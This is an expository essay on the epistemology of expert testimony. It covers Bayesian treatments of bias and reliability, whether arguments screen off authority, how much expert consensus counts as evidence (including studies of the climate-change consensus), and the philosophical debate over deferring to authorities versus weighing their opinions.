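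Bias differs from both ignorance and lying because its effect depends on the claim. In *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, Young and de‐Wit (2025) give the example of a politician who keeps defending her party's disastrous policies. She would also praise the party's next policy if it were a success, whereas a listener who had simply marked her down as unreliable would expect her to be wrong again and condemn it. In their model, an impartial expert's statements follow the truth, an impartial non-expert's are random, and a fully biased source says whatever suits their side.

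For example, suppose an impartial economist would affirm 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a ratio of 4.5. A listener thinks there is an even chance that the economist he is hearing is instead a government loyalist, who would praise any government policy and never criticize one. If she praises a policy, the chance of hearing that praise is 95% if the policy is good and 60% if it is bad, a ratio of only about 1.6. If she says the policy is harmful, the ratio is again 4.5, because speaking against her apparent interest shows that she isn't a loyalist.

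Testimony against interest can be stronger than impartial testimony when the speaker is reluctant. Imagine a company chemist who would admit that his firm's product is dangerous in 60% of the cases where it is, and in 2% of the cases where it isn't. He conceals many dangers, but when he admits one, the likelihood ratio is 30, enough to raise a prior of 10% to about 77%. The listener has to be right about the chemist's interests, though, because a chemist who is about to join a competitor may not be reluctant at all.

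Young and de‐Wit tested their model on 145 British participants, who read short dialogues set in an imaginary democracy. In each dialogue, James told Anne that a source had called a new government policy beneficial or harmful. The source was either the head of a policy research institute or a construction worker, and either supported the government, supported the opposition, or did not consistently support either. Participants then judged how confident Anne should be that the policy was good. As the model predicts, biased sources persuaded participants more when speaking against their own side.

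The model explained about 95% of the variation in average answers between conditions, though it matched individual answers less closely. When a construction worker who supported the government criticised its policy, participants found him more persuasive than a neutral construction worker, but the model predicted almost no difference. Young and de‐Wit attributed this to noise, partly because it didn't happen with the experts. Participants may instead have thought a supporter would need unusually good reasons to criticise his own side, as with the reluctant chemist.

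### When the listener is unsure about the expert

So far we have assumed that the listener knows how accurate the expert is. Usually she has to guess, and this limits how much any statement can convince her. Hahn and colleagues show the effect with a source whom the listener thinks 60% likely to be reliable. On the simplest assumptions, a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. The source will then affirm a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. This ratio of 4 can raise a prior of 50% to at most 80%, however strong the evidence he describes, because an unreliable source could have described it just as easily.

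Hahn and colleagues found that people allow for this. They gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales dialogues in which one person argues, for instance, that a drug is safe because tests have found no side effects. The evidence was one experiment or fifty, and the speaker had read about it in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Students rated how convinced the other person should be. They gave higher ratings when there were more experiments and when the source was better, and the number of experiments made more difference when the source was *Science*.

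A surprising statement should also change the listener's view of the source. If the same source, whom she considers 60% likely to be reliable, affirms a claim she had thought 1% likely, the claim's probability rises only to about 4%, while the probability that he is reliable falls to about 3%. This is reasonable when the 1% was reasonable. But the rule doesn't protect against a bad starting point, because someone whose 1% was a prejudice will make the same calculation and stop trusting a good expert.

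*The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) applies this approach to Walton's argument scheme. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which facts influence which others, with probabilities attached. What an expert says depends on whether the claim is true and on the expert's expertise (the ability to give accurate information) and trustworthiness (the intention to give it). According to Madsen's *Trump supported it?!* (2016), the paper suggests that expertise and trustworthiness may be enough to replace Walton's six questions, as long as nobody else in the conversation has a view. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme* (2022) builds a network from a reworked set of Walton's questions.

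Harris and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants read dialogues and rated, from 0 to 100, how convinced one character should be by an appeal to an expert. The ratings broadly agreed with the model. Young and de‐Wit report that it explained 80 to 90% of the variation in average ratings between conditions. That is a good fit, but averages hide differences between people, and Harris and colleagues had adjusted some of the model's numbers to match the ratings. Madsen adds that the ratings became noisier when another character disagreed with the expert's advice.

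Madsen tested a similar model without such an adjustment. In the summer of 2015 he asked 252 American voters how likely each of four kinds of source would be to support a good policy and a bad one. The table shows their average estimates and the likelihood ratio calculated from each pair.

| Source | Supports a good policy | Supports a bad policy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy expert | 80% | 23% | 3.6 |
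| Trustworthy non-expert | 58% | 42% | 1.4 |
| Untrustworthy expert | 35% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Untrustworthy non-expert | 18% | 71% | 0.25 |

The bottom row is odd, because a liar has to know the truth to be consistently wrong. A liar who knows nothing should be right about half the time by accident, which gives a ratio near 1, but the participants treated his support as strong evidence against a policy. Perhaps they were picturing politicians who back bad policies for their own gain, which would be bias in Young and de‐Wit's sense.

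A real politician doesn't fit neatly into one row, so the model averages the rows, weighting each by how likely the politician is to belong there. Madsen's participants, of whom 58% were Democrats and 14% Republicans, gave Donald Trump average ratings of 18 out of 100 for trustworthiness and 20 for expertise. From these ratings, the formula predicts that his support should lower belief in an unknown policy from 50% to 31%, which matches the participants' average answer. Support from Bernie Sanders, whom they rated much higher, raised belief to 65%. Across five candidates, the model explained 82% of the variation in average answers. For individual answers, it explained only 46% of the variation when a candidate supported the policy and 32% when a candidate attacked it.

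These results show that people, on average, respond to expertise and honesty roughly as they should under Bayes' rule. The case for the rule rests on probability theory, so it doesn't depend on whether people follow it. People do depart from it in some ways. In *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, participants rated how persuasive an expert witness was. With high-quality evidence, a likeable expert scored 84.5 and a dislikeable one 72.8, and the gap was about as large with poor evidence. It's hard to see how likeability could make testimony that much more accurate. The title finding of *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* is harder to assess, since a speaker's politics can be a good reason to discount a claim that suits her side.

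### Whether a good argument makes its author irrelevant

A listener can ask for the reasons behind an expert's verdict rather than accept the verdict alone. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) that once she fully knows the argument, she can learn very little more from knowing who made it.

He imagines Arthur, who hears one surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and another from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent. With nothing else to go on, Arthur gives Barry's claim a probability of 90% and Charles's 10%. Then both present full, equally good technical cases, and their references check out. If Arthur can follow the cases, Barry's claim now has a minor advantage at best. By contrast, when David gives Arthur a good argument about physics and Ernie gives him a bad one, Arthur still finds David's claim much more likely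 after learning that their credentials are the same.

Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. It runs for 10% of the night, and when it is running there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%. Learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because in this example night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. In probability terms, the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

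In his view, truth, arguments and experts form a similar chain. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and these convince the experts. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, but a listener who already has the arguments doesn't need the sign. He writes this as

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

which means that the probability of the claim, given the argument, stays the same when the listener also learns what the expert believes. This is a case of conditional independence: two things that normally go together, here the truth and the expert's belief, tell a person nothing more about each other once she knows a third. Put another way, once the listener knows the argument, the expert's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1, just like the car dealer's praise.

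The equation holds only if the listener knows how good the argument is, and hearing an argument is not enough to know that. Suppose three people each give a new mathematical proof an even chance of being sound, then read it and find no mistake. The first knows no mathematics and would not have found a mistake in any proof, so her confidence stays at 50%. The second is a student who would notice the mistake in 30% of unsound proofs, so his confidence rises to about 59%. The third is a specialist who would notice it in 99% of them, so her confidence rises to 99%.

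All three then learn that the author is an eminent mathematician. Suppose this fact has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and doesn't affect how easy the mistakes are to spot. The first reader goes from 50% to 82%, the student from 59% to about 87%, and the specialist from 99% to 99.8%. Yudkowsky's conclusion is nearly right for the specialist but quite wrong for the first reader, who can't judge the proof and has only its author's reputation to go on. He accepts this, and says that an argument is just "mystical syllables" to a listener without the technical ability to follow it.

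The student's position is the most awkward, because he has to judge how many mistakes he would have missed. One commenter on the essay wrote that people who can partly evaluate the arguments normally give authority too much credence. Another, writing in 2024, thought that much of the public now gives it too little. He observed that popular cranks do well with audiences who wrongly believe they can follow the technical details, and that a single flaw missed by a partial check can ruin an argument. The second commenter's point seems stronger for difficult subjects, because people get no warning when they miss a flaw.

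The equation also requires that the truth affect the expert's opinion only through the argument the listener has heard. Yudkowsky concedes that this is never quite true, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out. For instance, after Miriam Kastner reproduced the surface of the Getty kouros in her laboratory, a reader who understood every step of Stanley Margolis's case for the statue's age could still have been worse placed to judge it than a chemist who knew of her result. Experts also rely on experience that they can't put into words. A patient can learn the signs of shingles from a doctor but still lacks the doctor's experience of seeing hundreds of rashes.

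For these reasons, Yudkowsky would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who had fifty more years of experience, than to the same statement from himself. He thinks a strong argument easily outweighs this advantage, and mentions that he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books by doing the algebra.

Algebra is an unusually favourable case because the whole argument fits on the page. One commenter objected that, outside a few fields, people rarely present a full technical case to an audience able to follow it, and that the arguments they do present are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky himself named global warming as an exception in the comments. Because so many observations bear on it, he wrote, a reader who tries to check the evidence for himself will do even worse than one who tries to decide which authority to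 trust.

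## When many experts agree

A reader who follows Yudkowsky's advice about global warming and looks for an authority to trust will soon hear that nearly all climate scientists agree. Agreement among nearly all the relevant experts is called a consensus. Whether a thousand experts are much better evidence than one depends on how each of them formed the opinion.

In the shingles example, one doctor's diagnosis, with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, raised a 10% prior to about 33%. Suppose two equally good colleagues examine the patient separately and also diagnose shingles. If the three doctors' mistakes are unrelated, the listener multiplies the odds by 4.5 three times in all, and the probability rises to about 91%. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 have shingles, and all three doctors diagnose it in about 73 of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 100). Of the other 900, all three wrongly diagnose shingles in about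 7.

Now suppose the colleagues sign whatever the first doctor wrote without seeing the patient. Her wrong diagnoses then carry three signatures, just as her right ones do, so the probability stays at 33%.

Many second opinions fall in between. Imagine a second doctor who reads the first one's notes, agrees whenever a diagnosis of shingles is right, and catches half of the wrong ones. Her agreement is twice as likely if the patient has shingles as if he doesn't, so it raises the probability of shingles from 33% to 50%. A fully independent second opinion would have raised it to 69%.

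Ten independent diagnoses would turn the same 10% prior into odds of more than 300,000 to 1. Ten real diagnoses don't justify that much confidence, because doctors' mistakes are related. If a rare condition looks exactly like shingles, the tenth doctor will probably misdiagnose it as easily as the first.

### Gurus, rumours and copied opinions

Goldman uses the example of a guru to show why a novice can't always side with the larger number of experts. The guru's followers take all their opinions from him, so a novice who already knows what he thinks learns nothing more from hearing that a thousand followers agree. Likewise, someone who has heard a rumour once gains nothing by hearing it from three more people if she knows that they all accepted it uncritically.

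His general rule, now known as the non-independence principle, is that when a novice knows that several opinions depend totally on one another, only one of them should affect her belief. He derives it from Bayes' rule. If two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio of their agreement is the product of two fractions:

P(X believes it | true) / P(X believes it | false)

× P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is true) / P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is false)

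The top fraction is what X's opinion is worth alone, such as 4.5 for the first doctor. The bottom fraction is what Y adds. A blind follower agrees with X every time, whether X is right or wrong, so the bottom fraction is 1 divided by 1. If Y follows X only 80% of the time, regardless of the truth, the fraction is 0.8 divided by 0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

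A second expert's agreement counts as extra evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The second expert might, for instance, run a separate experiment or check the first expert's reasons for flaws the first had missed.

A large majority can therefore be weaker evidence than a small minority. Suppose twenty doctors at a clinic repeat their director's diagnosis of shingles, while one outside doctor examines the patient and rules it out. If the chance of shingles starts at 50%, the clinic's shared diagnosis multiplies the odds by 4.5 only once. The outsider's "no", which had a likelihood ratio of one eighth, then lowers the probability to 36%. Goldman gives the example that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

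The philosopher David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that the principle isn't true in general. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his reply with the example of a weather forecaster. Her followers are non-discriminating reflectors because they repeat whatever she predicts, right or wrong. But they follow her because they know how often she has been right, which they may be good at judging even if they are bad at meteorology. A newcomer who learns that many sensible people rely on her therefore gains a reason to believe the forecast.

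Both positions are partly right, and Barnett's *Belief Dependence* shows when each applies. In his example, Chad copies an exam answer from Beth after deciding that she is good at logic. An onlooker who didn't know Chad's opinion of Beth can infer it from the matching answers, and should trust Beth's answer a little more. But if the onlooker already knew that Chad rated her highly, the copied answer adds nothing, because his opinion would be just as good a reason to trust her if he had been ill and missed the exam.

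So Coady is right that a well-chosen following is evidence about the forecaster, though the repeated forecasts are not further evidence about the weather, as Goldman argues. In the shingles example, the listener already knows how accurate the first doctor is, so he learns nothing new about her from the colleagues who copy her. If he had been unsure whether she was competent, their trust could have raised his confidence in her opinion, but never above what a doctor known to be competent would deserve.

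The followers must also have chosen their leader separately. Coady himself draws on what economists call information cascades, in which people decide one after another and see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. If the first two people accept a claim, the third may sensibly accept it too, even if her own evidence points the other way. The fourth person and everyone after that are in the same position. A thousand people may then each sensibly agree, based only on what the first two knew.

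In *What to Believe Now*, Coady is more optimistic about rumours than Goldman is. He argues that people tend to pass on only what they find plausible, so a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads. Alexandra (2014), in a review of the book, accepts this for workplaces, where research has found that rumours tend to be accurate and to become more so over time. Colleagues have a stake in the truth, and some can check it. But Alexandra objects that the medieval rumour that Jews murdered Christian children spread because it suited what its hearers already believed, so its wide circulation was no reason to believe it. This objection seems right, and it applies to experts too, since a claim can spread through a profession by fitting a mistaken belief its members share.

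How researchers communicate also matters. Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, modelled researchers who each test one pill and must ask others about the rest. They can compare patients' results with researchers who study the same pill, but can exchange only conclusions with everyone else. The reliability of simple rules, such as believing what most people seem to believe, depended strongly on how often people misreported conclusions and on whether specialists talked mainly to one another.

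### Majorities and shared evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem that makes majorities look very trustworthy. It concerns a majority vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that under these conditions a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach the right answer, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

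Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. With three voters, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. A majority of eleven is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and a majority of eleven is right only about 25% of the time.

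Voters can fail to be independent even if they never talk to each other. If they heard the same witness or learned the same method, they tend to be right or wrong together. A secret ballot stops them from copying each other, but it doesn't remove these common causes.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out how shared evidence affects Condorcet's theorem. They imagine that the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Every juror sees the hair, and adding jurors provides no new evidence. An observer who knew the defendant was innocent and saw the first ten jurors vote "guilty" would expect the eleventh to do the same. In Condorcet's model, by contrast, the first ten votes would not help an observer who knew the truth predict the eleventh.

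In their model, adding jurors improves the jury's reading of the evidence but not the evidence itself. Suppose the evidence is misleading in 10% of trials, and each juror has a 60% chance of reading it as an ideal observer would. One juror then reaches the correct verdict 58% of the time, and a majority of eleven does so about 70% of the time. A majority of a million would be right about 90% of the time, and adding more jurors could not raise that figure. When the evidence is misleading, adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely.

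Barnett gives a more extreme case. Millions of people can tell a chicken's sex from its strut, and one woman, Dawn, uses its head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. When everyone else calls a certain chicken male and Dawn calls it female, the chance that it is male is about even. The millions may have discovered their method separately and never met, but anyone who knows that they all use it can predict that they will agree. Barnett therefore measures dependence by how predictable the agreement was beforehand. (Two very accurate experts will often agree simply because both are right, so he asks whether knowing one opinion helps to predict the other once the truth is taken as given.)

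Experts in one field are likely to make the same mistakes, since they learn from the same textbooks and use the same methods. Their training also makes them more accurate, so they are usually a better guide than a varied group of untrained people. But after the first few experts agree, it is more useful to ask how many separate methods and sets of data support their conclusion than to count how many more experts share it.

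### When a consensus is a sign of knowledge

Some scientific consensuses have turned out to be wrong. Miller points out in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that researchers can agree for reasons that have little to do with the truth, such as a common enemy or a shared bias. He proposes that a consensus is likely to rest on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it, and gives three conditions for this. The researchers must mean the same things by their terms and share basic standards of evidence, since otherwise they may only appear to agree. The evidence should seem to come from a variety of methods. The researchers should also be socially diverse, for example in their politics and employers.

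The conditions work by ruling out explanations for the agreement other than the claim being true. If conservatives and liberals agree, politics is unlikely to explain it, and if ice cores and thermometers lead to the same conclusion, a faulty instrument is unlikely to be the reason. An outsider can check who employs the researchers more easily than whether two methods are independent, which may take an expert to judge.

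Keeping experts apart, so that their opinions stay independent, does not necessarily make their agreement more reliable. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a proof in 2020 that agreement is more reliable when experts decide more autonomously, but Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, found a gap in it. Dellsén compares two groups whose members are individually just as likely to accept a claim, and assumes that both groups are equally likely to agree on the claim when it is true. The less independent group agrees more often overall, so under this assumption all its extra agreement must come when the claim is false. Wright objects that Dellsén gives no reason for this assumption. If the groups were instead equally likely to agree on the claim when it is false, the result would be reversed.

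Discussion can make the three doctors' agreement stronger evidence. Working separately, they all diagnose shingles in 73% of patients who have it and 0.8% of those who don't, a ratio of about 91. Suppose that after comparing notes they agree on shingles in 90% of patients who have it and 0.5% of those who don't. Their opinions are now more dependent, but the ratio has risen to 180. Discussion can have this effect because one doctor may know something that exposes another's mistake. Wright wants to avoid a doctor giving in to her colleagues without using her own knowledge. He also notes that ten identical experts who each decided alone would be like one person checking the same evidence ten times.

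In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), the American historian of science Naomi Oreskes likewise argues that scientific claims deserve trust because a community has examined them critically, in peer review, at conferences and in later research. She adds that a diverse community is better at noticing assumptions its members would otherwise share. On this account, a claim that many able people have tried and failed to refute has better support than one that the same number accepted without much thought. Scrutiny of this kind seems a better guide than independence alone, although it is harder to quantify.

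An outsider usually can't watch this criticism happen, but she can see whether experts contradict each other in public. Dellsén has argued that such disagreement makes the points on which the experts do agree more credible, though people often treat it as a reason to distrust the whole field. Experts who readily disagree about other questions are less likely to be agreeing on these points out of conformity.

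Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. She also thinks there is a 50% chance that the field is conformist and would present a consensus whether or not the claim is true. If the field is open instead, it would reach consensus on 60% of such claims when they are true and on 1% when they are false. Hearing of a consensus then raises her confidence in the claim from 50% to only about 61%. If she had seen experts in the field argue loudly about other matters, and so put the chance of conformity at just 10%, the same consensus would raise her confidence to about 85%.

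This argument is weakest when some questions are more dangerous to discuss than others. Economists may argue freely about tax rates but keep quiet about a claim that would get them fired, so their debate about taxes is little evidence that they could speak freely about that claim. Milder pressure is also common. Wright describes the Norwegian and Swedish expert commissions whose reports often state a consensus. A united report is thought to carry more weight, which can push members to go along with the others. Anonymous surveys can help because they let people disagree with little risk. Open letters, including those by AI researchers, do not show how many people read them and refused to sign.

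A few dissenters with good media access sometimes create the opposite distortion by making a field look more divided than it is. Someone who suspects either distortion needs to know what the experts think, and several researchers have tried to find this out for climate change.

### The consensus on climate change

For *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), Oreskes read 928 abstracts of papers on global climate change published between 1993 and 2003. None rejected the view that humans are warming the planet. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), by John Cook and colleagues, covered nearly 12,000 abstracts. About two thirds expressed no opinion on the cause of the warming. Of the rest, 97% agreed that humans are causing it. When Cook's team asked scientists to rate their own papers, the share that agreed was almost the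 same.

Leaving out the abstracts that expressed no opinion was reasonable, though critics have objected to it. A paper on cloud droplets doesn't need to argue that humans are causing warming, just as a paper on tides doesn't need to argue for gravity. A better criticism is that paper counts give prolific authors more weight and miss doubts that people keep to themselves. Surveys of scientists avoid both problems and have also found about 97% agreement among the most active climate researchers.

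The 97% figure is the share of papers or scientists that agree humans are causing the warming, not the probability that the claim is true. That probability depends on how likely such agreement would be if the claim were false. If all the papers relied on one temperature record, 97% agreement might be only slightly stronger evidence than the opinion of the team that compiled the record.

Alexandra, following Coady, thinks a layperson should side with the majority even if most of its members were repeating a few colleagues and most of the dissenters had studied the evidence themselves. The argument is that climate scientists are good judges of which colleagues to believe. The view is too strong as a general rule. The majority's trust would show that those few colleagues are competent, but several competent dissenters with separate evidence could still outweigh them.

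The case for human-caused warming doesn't depend on that rule, because the evidence comes from many sources. Thermometers on land, measurements of heat in the oceans and satellite readings all show warming. The upper atmosphere has cooled, as physicists expect if greenhouse gases are responsible but not if the sun has grown brighter. The physicist Richard Muller, who had doubted the quality of the temperature records, led a new analysis of them, partly funded by a foundation run by the oil billionaire Charles Koch. In 2012 Muller announced that the warming was real and that humans were almost entirely the cause. Few people could have predicted his agreement, so by Barnett's measure it was much stronger evidence than another endorsement from a scientist who already agreed.

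Most people know that climate scientists largely agree but underestimate how much they agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people, recruited online. Before seeing any message, they guessed on average that about 85% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The average guess ranged from 76% in China to just under 90% in Germany. Each participant then read a message that 97% of climate scientists agree, the same message plus a statement that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, or an unrelated control message.

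The 97% message corrected people's estimates of the agreement by about 0.47 standard deviations compared with the control group, a moderate effect. It had much less effect on their own beliefs. Belief that humans are the main cause rose by 0.10 standard deviations, belief that the climate is changing by 0.06, and worry by about 0.05. The experiment found no direct effect on support for public action, and the sentence about a crisis didn't add to the effects on belief or worry. The samples weren't representative, since 68% of participants had a university degree, and only nine people took part in Lebanon.

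People who distrusted climate scientists and people on the political right corrected their estimates more than others did, apparently because their first guesses were further from 97%. The message therefore didn't backfire with the groups most likely to resist it, as some psychologists had feared it would.

The small change in belief does not necessarily mean that people reasoned badly. Someone who thought 85% of climate scientists agreed already had most of the evidence their agreement could provide. A person who attributes the agreement to groupthink would expect groupthink to produce 97% as easily as 85%, so the higher figure gives him little reason to change his mind. He might learn more from Muller's story, which the message left out.

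## Whether to defer to experts or to weigh their opinion

Someone who learns that nearly all climate scientists agree can weigh this fact with her own view of the evidence, using something like Bayes' rule, or she can set her own view aside and believe what the scientists believe. Philosophers disagree about which is more rational for a person who knows much less than the experts.

### Reasons that other people hold

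In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the American philosopher John Hardwig begins with things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Life is too short to look into all of these beliefs, and some may be beyond him. He struggled with first-year calculus, so he can't read the books and articles that support the theory of relativity, but he doesn't think it irrational to believe the theory. Hardwig thinks a layperson can rationally believe a claim if she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it, even if she couldn't understand the expert's reasons.

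Scientists depend on one another in the same way, since a physicist who accepted only what she had checked herself would know very little physics. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists collected the data, and five groups then searched more than two million pictures and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was calculated.

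Hardwig also draws a stronger conclusion, that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A layperson may raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it is good. The layperson may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems good to her. She may refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. If the best experts disagree, she should suspend judgement or admit that she has no rational basis for choosing. Hardwig says that even a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on his illness and then make his own diagnosis.

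His examples show that people often have to believe things without knowing the evidence, but not that someone who has some evidence should ignore it.

### Replacing one's own reasons

The best-known argument for deferring to experts instead of weighing their opinion comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing mainly about practical authority. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing that requirement alongside her hurry or her fear of a fine. Raz called such a reason preemptive, because it replaces the driver's other reasons instead of joining them. He thought people should normally accept an authority if they would act on their own reasons more successfully by obeying it than by deciding for themselves what to do.

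The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended this account to belief in a 2012 book, which she summarises and defends in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). On her view, the fact that an authority believes a claim replaces a person's other reasons for or against it. The person doesn't have to forget those reasons, but they no longer count towards what to believe. People should treat someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by trying to figure it out themselves.

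Raz and Zagzebski support preemption with what critics call the track-record argument. Applied to a patient and a doctor, it runs:

1. On some range of questions, the doctor is right more often than the patient.
2. A patient who treats the doctor's opinion as one reason among others will sometimes still prefer her own answer.
3. When she does, she gives up the doctor's accuracy for her own, which is lower.
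4. So she will be right most often if the doctor's opinion replaces her own reasons altogether.

Suppose that over the years a patient faces 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom needs treatment. The doctor would answer 90 of them correctly and the patient 60. If their mistakes are unrelated, the questions divide like this:

| | Patient right | Patient wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 54 | 36 |
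| Doctor wrong | 6 | 4 |

The doctor and the patient disagree on 42 questions, and the doctor is right on 36 of them. If the patient overrides him in a third of the disagreements, picked more or less at random, she loses 12 correct answers and gains 2. She ends up with 80 correct answers instead of the 90 she would have had by always following him.

Raz wrote that when a person overrides the authority, her rate of mistakes stays what it was when she judged alone. But the patient in this example is wrong 40% of the time when she judges alone and six times out of seven when she disagrees with the doctor, because disagreeing with a good doctor is itself a sign of error.

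Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats predict whether a light will flash red or green. If it flashes green 75% of the time, people tend to guess green 75% of the time, so they are right in only about 62% of cases. Rats choose green every time and are right in 75%. She concludes that people who have identified an expert should always follow the expert's advice, just as the rats always choose green.

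But the patient scored poorly because she gave her own opinion too much weight. The doctor's answer has a likelihood ratio of 9 (90 divided by 10) and the patient's has a ratio of 1.5 (60 divided by 40). If both answers to a question are equally likely at the start, the odds are 6 to 1 in the doctor's favour when the two disagree. A patient who weighs the opinions properly will therefore follow the doctor every time and get 90 answers right. She will also know that his answer is about 93% likely to be right when she independently agrees with him and about 86% likely when she doesn't, whereas a patient who ignored her own opinion would put both figures at 90%.

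Lackey makes the same point without the arithmetic in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Even if people should always follow an authority, they can do so by treating the authority's opinion as strong enough to outweigh everything else.

The philosopher Arnon Keren accepts preemption but rejects this argument for it. In Raz's example, an investor must either sell some shares or keep them. Keren points out in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that a person deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. If the patient suspended judgement whenever she and the doctor disagreed, she would hold 4 false beliefs instead of 10.

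Zagzebski replies that the doctor can also suspend judgement by saying that the evidence is inconclusive, and the patient can follow him in that too. This doesn't fully answer Keren, because the patient may know that she disagrees with the doctor when he doesn't know it. But by suspending judgement she would also give up 36 true beliefs to avoid 6 false ones, which is worthwhile only if a false belief is more than six times as bad as a true one is good. Zagzebski accepts that the answer depends partly on how much a person hates error compared with how much she loves truth.

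### Outrageous advice

Jennifer Lackey, an American philosopher, objects that preemption leaves people with no grounds to reject an authority's claim, even when it is terrible. She imagines a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morality. He tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, she can't count what she knows about men and women against his claim, and it becomes rational for her to believe him.

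It is also unclear how she could notice that anything was wrong. The pastor's claim is absurd because it fits so badly with everything else she knows, and she can notice that only by comparing his word with her own evidence. Zagzebski had considered a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life, and answered that the patient can stop regarding him as an authority, because the patient trusts her belief that she shouldn't take so many pills more than her judgement that he is a good guide. Lackey replies that this is just weighing evidence.

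She adds that preemption gives no guidance when two authorities contradict each other, since it doesn't allow the patient to weigh one against the other. It can also do lasting harm, because a person who has ignored all other evidence for years will have very little to rely on if they lose faith in their authority.

Lackey would treat every expert as an adviser, whose testimony is evidence to weigh with the rest. Jurors already do this when they hear experts from both sides. An adviser's testimony can still be nearly decisive, as when a juror who knows nothing about gunshot residue has plenty of evidence that the forensic scientist is reliable and no contrary evidence.

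Advisers should also be able to explain themselves. In Lackey's example, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on a competent colleague who had no time to give her any details. The diagnosis is correct, but Lackey thinks the oncologist shouldn't have stated it flatly, because she couldn't have answered any questions about it. That seems right about what doctors owe their patients, but it has less bearing on whether the patient should believe her, since his evidence is about as good as if the colleague had told him directly.

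Lackey hopes her model will help when experts disagree, because a layperson can tell which expert explains clearly and listens well even if she can't tell who is right. These are good qualities in an adviser but weak evidence of accuracy, as the German television debate about diesel fumes suggests.

### What a layperson may still use

Preemptionists have answered some of these objections by changing their argument. In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann argue that an authority's opinion undercuts a layperson's own reasoning, much as learning that a red lamp is shining on an object undercuts the impression that the object is red. On this view, when a patient learns what her doctor thinks, she learns that someone better at the task has already evaluated her evidence, so she should stop relying on her own evaluation.

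Grundmann sets out the reasoning in *Preemptive Authority*. If the patient combines her evidence with the doctor's opinion, she will end up at least slightly more or less confident than he is. But he has already taken that evidence into account and is better at judging it, so any difference is probably a mistake on her part, such as counting the same evidence twice.

Grundmann limits the argument to cases where the patient has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the doctor lacks, that the doctor is relying on matters outside his field, or that the evidence reasonably supports more than one answer. He thinks laypeople dealing with experts usually meet these conditions.

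In medicine the first condition often fails. The patient may be the only person who knows that her rash appeared the day after she changed her detergent. Grundmann himself says that a patient in terrible pain needn't believe a doctor who concludes from a brain scan that she has none. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, retells a story from the logician Józef Bocheński. As a trainee pilot, Bocheński carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and set off without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, although the instructor probably hadn't considered his reasons. A patient whose doctor hasn't considered what she knows can usually do better by telling him and seeing whether he changes his mind. Both Lackey and Grundmann could recommend this.

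Even when the conditions hold, the argument seems too strong. A doctor who has considered all the evidence can still misread it. A second reader adds a little information if they do better than chance and their mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's, just as extra jurors help a jury read the same evidence correctly. Jäger describes a related argument from the philosopher Katherine Dormandy, that an authority's opinion plus another good reason can support a claim better than the opinion alone. But a patient who could only guess loses nothing by following Grundmann's advice.

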